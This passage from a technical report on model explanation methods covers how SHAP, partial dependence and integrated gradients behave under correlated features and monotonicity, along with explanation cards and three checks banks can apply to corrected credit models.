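SHAP ranked first and LIME last. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects did not differ significantly, although Apley designed accumulated local effects for correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the method's advantage with correlated features and its difficulties with interactions cancel out, but they did not test this.

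Rescaling reduced SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so the partial dependence curves mostly had a useful shape but the wrong scale. This matters for target functions because a statement about direction depends only on a curve's shape, while the constants in a formula such as a + bk also depend on its scale.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence has no such problem when all features are independent. The other features then have the same distribution at every value of the chosen feature, so partial dependence equals the model's average prediction among real cases with that value. Under independence, the sum of the curves also approximates the model as closely as any sum of single-feature curves can. Rescaling the curves therefore cannot improve the approximation, and the remaining difference from the model consists of interactions.

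They checked this on nine artificial designs with controlled correlations. In all five designs with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets. The ranking in the table therefore depends on how strongly the features are related.

Rescaling the partial dependence curves helped more as the correlation between features grew. At a correlation of 0.3, it improved R² by only 1% to 2%. At 0.85, it improved R² by 4% for random forests and 7% for boosted trees, but by 38% for support vector machines and 59% for neural networks. The likely reason for the difference between models, which the study did not test directly, is that trees can only output values learned from real cases, while smooth models can produce extreme values for unlikely ones. A simple calculation shows that these unlikely cases can be common.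 If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.85 and one is set two standard deviations above its mean, about three quarters of the other feature's values fall outside the range that contains 95% of real cases there.

The fitted factors are also a warning sign that is easy to compute. If a bank computes all the partial dependence curves and finds that rescaling them predicts the model's output much better on new cases, it should not trust constants taken from those curves. Selbæk and Hammer caution that the gain from rescaling also depends on the type of model. For random forests, the gain was negative even with independent features, so zero is not always the right reference point.

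The artificial designs also contained terms such as x₁x₂, which do not affect any single-feature curve when the features are independent and average zero. In the most extreme design, about three quarters of the signal's variation came from such terms. A modeller could correct all eight curves of such a model perfectly without examining most of its behaviour.

The average scores for partial dependence are probably somewhat too favorable. Selbæk and Hammer removed one real data set because the rebuilt predictions for a support vector machine were so poor that they dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

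### Misleading explanations of monotone models

A curve that runs in the wrong direction does not always mean that the model is wrong. SHAP dependence plots compare different people, so they can fall even when the model is monotonically increasing. A fall in an ICE, partial dependence or accumulated local effects curve does prove that the model is not monotonically increasing, because such a model cannot produce one.

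For example, suppose a model predicts a loss of 1% of the loan for each past-due payment. One borrower has two past-due payments and a loan of 50,000 dollars, so the predicted loss is 1,000 dollars. Another has three and a loan of 10,000 dollars, so the predicted loss is 300 dollars. With a baseline of no past-due payments and no loan, the Shapley formula divides each loss equally between the two features, so past-due payments account for 500 dollars in the first case and 150 in the second. A plot of these amounts against the number of past-due payments falls from two to three, even though another past-due payment would raise the predicted loss for both borrowers. An expert who changed the model to make the plot rise would make a correct model worse.

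Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, examined which expectations about monotone models carry over to attributions. He distinguishes three kinds of monotonicity:

- Individual: raising one feature never lowers the prediction.
- Weak pairwise: when two features have equal values, raising the more important one has at least as large an effect. For a science degree, an applicant with equal scores in mathematics and verbal reasoning gains more from a better mathematics score.
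- Strong pairwise: raising the more important feature has at least as large an effect whatever the two values are. Another payment that is more than two months late always counts for at least as much as another that is one to two months late.

Chen compared two attribution methods that start from a baseline case, such as an applicant with zeros for all features. The baseline Shapley value switches features to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Integrated gradients moves all features to their actual values together in small steps and adds up each feature's contribution across the steps.

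| Expectation when the model is monotone | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A feature above its baseline never has a negative attribution | Yes | Yes |
| A feature's attribution never falls when the feature rises | Yes | No |
| At equal values, the more important feature has at least as large an attribution | Yes | Yes |
| Per unit, the more important feature always has at least as large an attribution | No | Yes |

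The third row requires the two features to have the same baseline. Chen demonstrates the second row's failure with the function x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), which rises with both inputs when they are positive. With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the function from 0.50 to 0.75. But the amount integrated gradients attributes to x₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.19, because the path from the baseline now runs through different points.

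For the fourth row, he uses ln(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ could be the number of payments more than two months late and x₂ the number that are one to two months late. One more unit of x₁ always raises the output more than one more unit of x₂. For an applicant with four of the longer delays and one of the shorter ones, the baseline Shapley values are about 2.7 and 1.3, or 0.7 for each longer delay and 1.3 for the shorter one. The applicant could conclude that shorter delays are worse. Integrated gradients gives 0.8 per longer delay and 0.7 for the shorter one, which is the right order.

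The most relevant case for checking a corrected model is a neural network that Chen trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. When he raised one applicant's number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to two, the predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, which violated the monotonicity rule. Yet the feature's baseline Shapley value rose. Its integrated gradients attribution fell, but that can also happen in a monotone model. Only the direct comparison of the two predictions, which is one step of an ICE curve, proved the violation.

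### Monotonicity in financial text

In text, features have no natural scale, but one word can still be more positive than another. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) extend the analysis to language models that read financial text. They prove that the baseline Shapley value respects several such orderings if the model does. They illustrate this with FinBERT, which rates the tone of financial statements, here from −1 to 1.

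Chen and Guo compared a neutral baseline sentence with a report of "stable" and then of "strong" earnings. The attribution was 0.57 for "stable" and 0.95 for "strong", so the step from neutral to "stable" is larger than the step from "stable" to "strong". The Shapley value also levels off in this way whenever the model's output levels off in every context.

The baseline Shapley value passes Chen and Guo's 2026 test for pairs of features but failed Chen's 2023 test because the two tests compare different quantities. In 2023, Chen divided each attribution by the size of the feature's change. Chen and Guo compare whole attributions, because a change from "financial statement" to "earnings" cannot be measured in units. In the late-payments example, the whole attributions of 2.7 and 1.3 are also in the right order.

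Two Shapley values are comparable if they concern the same feature in two models or two features in the same model, but not if both the feature and the model differ. For example, they cannot show whether "gross margin" matters more in a model for one company than "earnings" does in a model for another.

These results assume that the model behaves as expected, which the method does not ensure. A second language model, for example, assigned the hedge fund Voleon a 64% probability of being a technology company and a 14% probability of being a finance company. According to the attributions, the phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the probability for technology. Chen and Guo suggest further training on financial text, since the explanation alone does not correct the classification.

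### When a SHAP plot describes a change in prediction

SHAP values that rise with age don't always mean that the model would predict a higher risk if a patient were older, though a doctor would probably read them that way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model of heart disease. Among a patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP values for age rose with age, but increasing only the patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk.

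This is because a prediction is the sum of all SHAP values, while the plot shows only one of them. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features. For example, the model may treat chest pain during exercise as a warning sign only at certain ages. The plot exactly matches the change in prediction only if the model is additive, so that each SHAP value depends only on its own feature.

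A model that is not additive overall may still be nearly additive for similar patients. Günther and colleagues measure this by how much a feature's SHAP values vary among patients with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for each of d features, an additive model can approximate the original one for these patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This guarantee is weak when there are many features. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the SHAP values have a standard deviation of only 0.01 at each feature value, but the typical error of the approximation could be as large as 0.1.

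The explanation cards in the paper's title therefore add a direct check to the plot. For every patient in the region, the model's provider varies the age and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two dotted lines around the SHAP values. The doctor can use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

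The dotted lines would reveal the problem in the 80/20 example, because one would rise and the other would fall. But a single unusual patient can push a line outwards, so the card cannot show how many patients have a falling prediction, whether one in 50 or ten in 50. A bank that wants to correct a model also needs that number.

### Knowledge in the explanation alone

When Jeyasothy and colleagues adapt an explanation to what a user knows, the model stays as it is. Among all possible explanations e, their method chooses the one with the lowest combined cost

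penalty(e) + λ · incompatibility(e, E)

where E is the user's knowledge. For a counterfactual explanation, the penalty is the squared distance between the case and its changed version, and the incompatibility is the part of this distance that comes from unfamiliar features. The trained classifier appears only in the condition that the changed case must receive a different prediction, so no choice of λ can alter a single prediction.

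In the tests, the user's knowledge was the set of features in a small decision tree. On breast cancer data, the method reduced the average squared change in unfamiliar features from 7.27 to 1.25, while the total squared change rose from 8.82 to 10.74. For 11% of the test cases, no counterfactual changed only familiar features, so a compromise was necessary.

Such advice is only as reliable as the model, however easy it is to understand. Günther and colleagues give the example of a bank that advises a loan applicant to increase her account balance by 10,000 dollars. She will assume that a larger increase would also be enough. But if the model is not monotone, a larger increase might lead to a rejection, and she would not learn this from an explanation in familiar terms.

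Jeyasothy and colleagues suggest that, for expert users, the incompatibility could measure how far an explanation departs from the expert's understanding of the field. But if the expert used the same explanation to check the model, her agreement would no longer be evidence that the model is right, because the method would tend to select explanations she agrees with.

### Three checks for a corrected model

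The first check is accuracy on cases with known outcomes that were not used in training or correction. This would have caught the additive correction that produced a perfect curve but gave good applicants a negative risk. If the bank uses the predictions as probabilities, it should also compare Brier scores before and after the correction. Slightly worse results may be acceptable if the expert has good reason to distrust the outcomes, as in the asthma example.

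The bank should then compare the new partial dependence curve with the target, again on new cases. The mean squared gap between the two curves measures the overall match, and the largest gap shows whether a dip remains. If the features are strongly correlated, the bank should also check how much of the curve comes from feature combinations that are rare in its data. A close match is not evidence that the target was right.

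The third check is the share of individual violations:

applicants whose ICE curve falls by more than a small tolerance / all applicants checked

Claes and colleagues evaluate their networks by prediction error and by distance from the true partial dependence, but neither measure shows how many individual predictions move in the wrong direction. A model that is monotone by construction does not need to be checked for these violations. For any other model, the bank can count them in the ICE curves it already computed for the partial dependence. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants shows a violation, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all similar applicants would.

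The size and location of a violation also matter. A fall of 0.001 has little practical importance, and a fall between three and four past-due payments matters less for an applicant who has never missed a payment. The bank can therefore separately count violations between an applicant's actual number of past-due payments and the next higher or lower number. If the applicants with falling curves have something in common, such as being self-employed, the bank should ask the expert about them before forcing their curves to rise.
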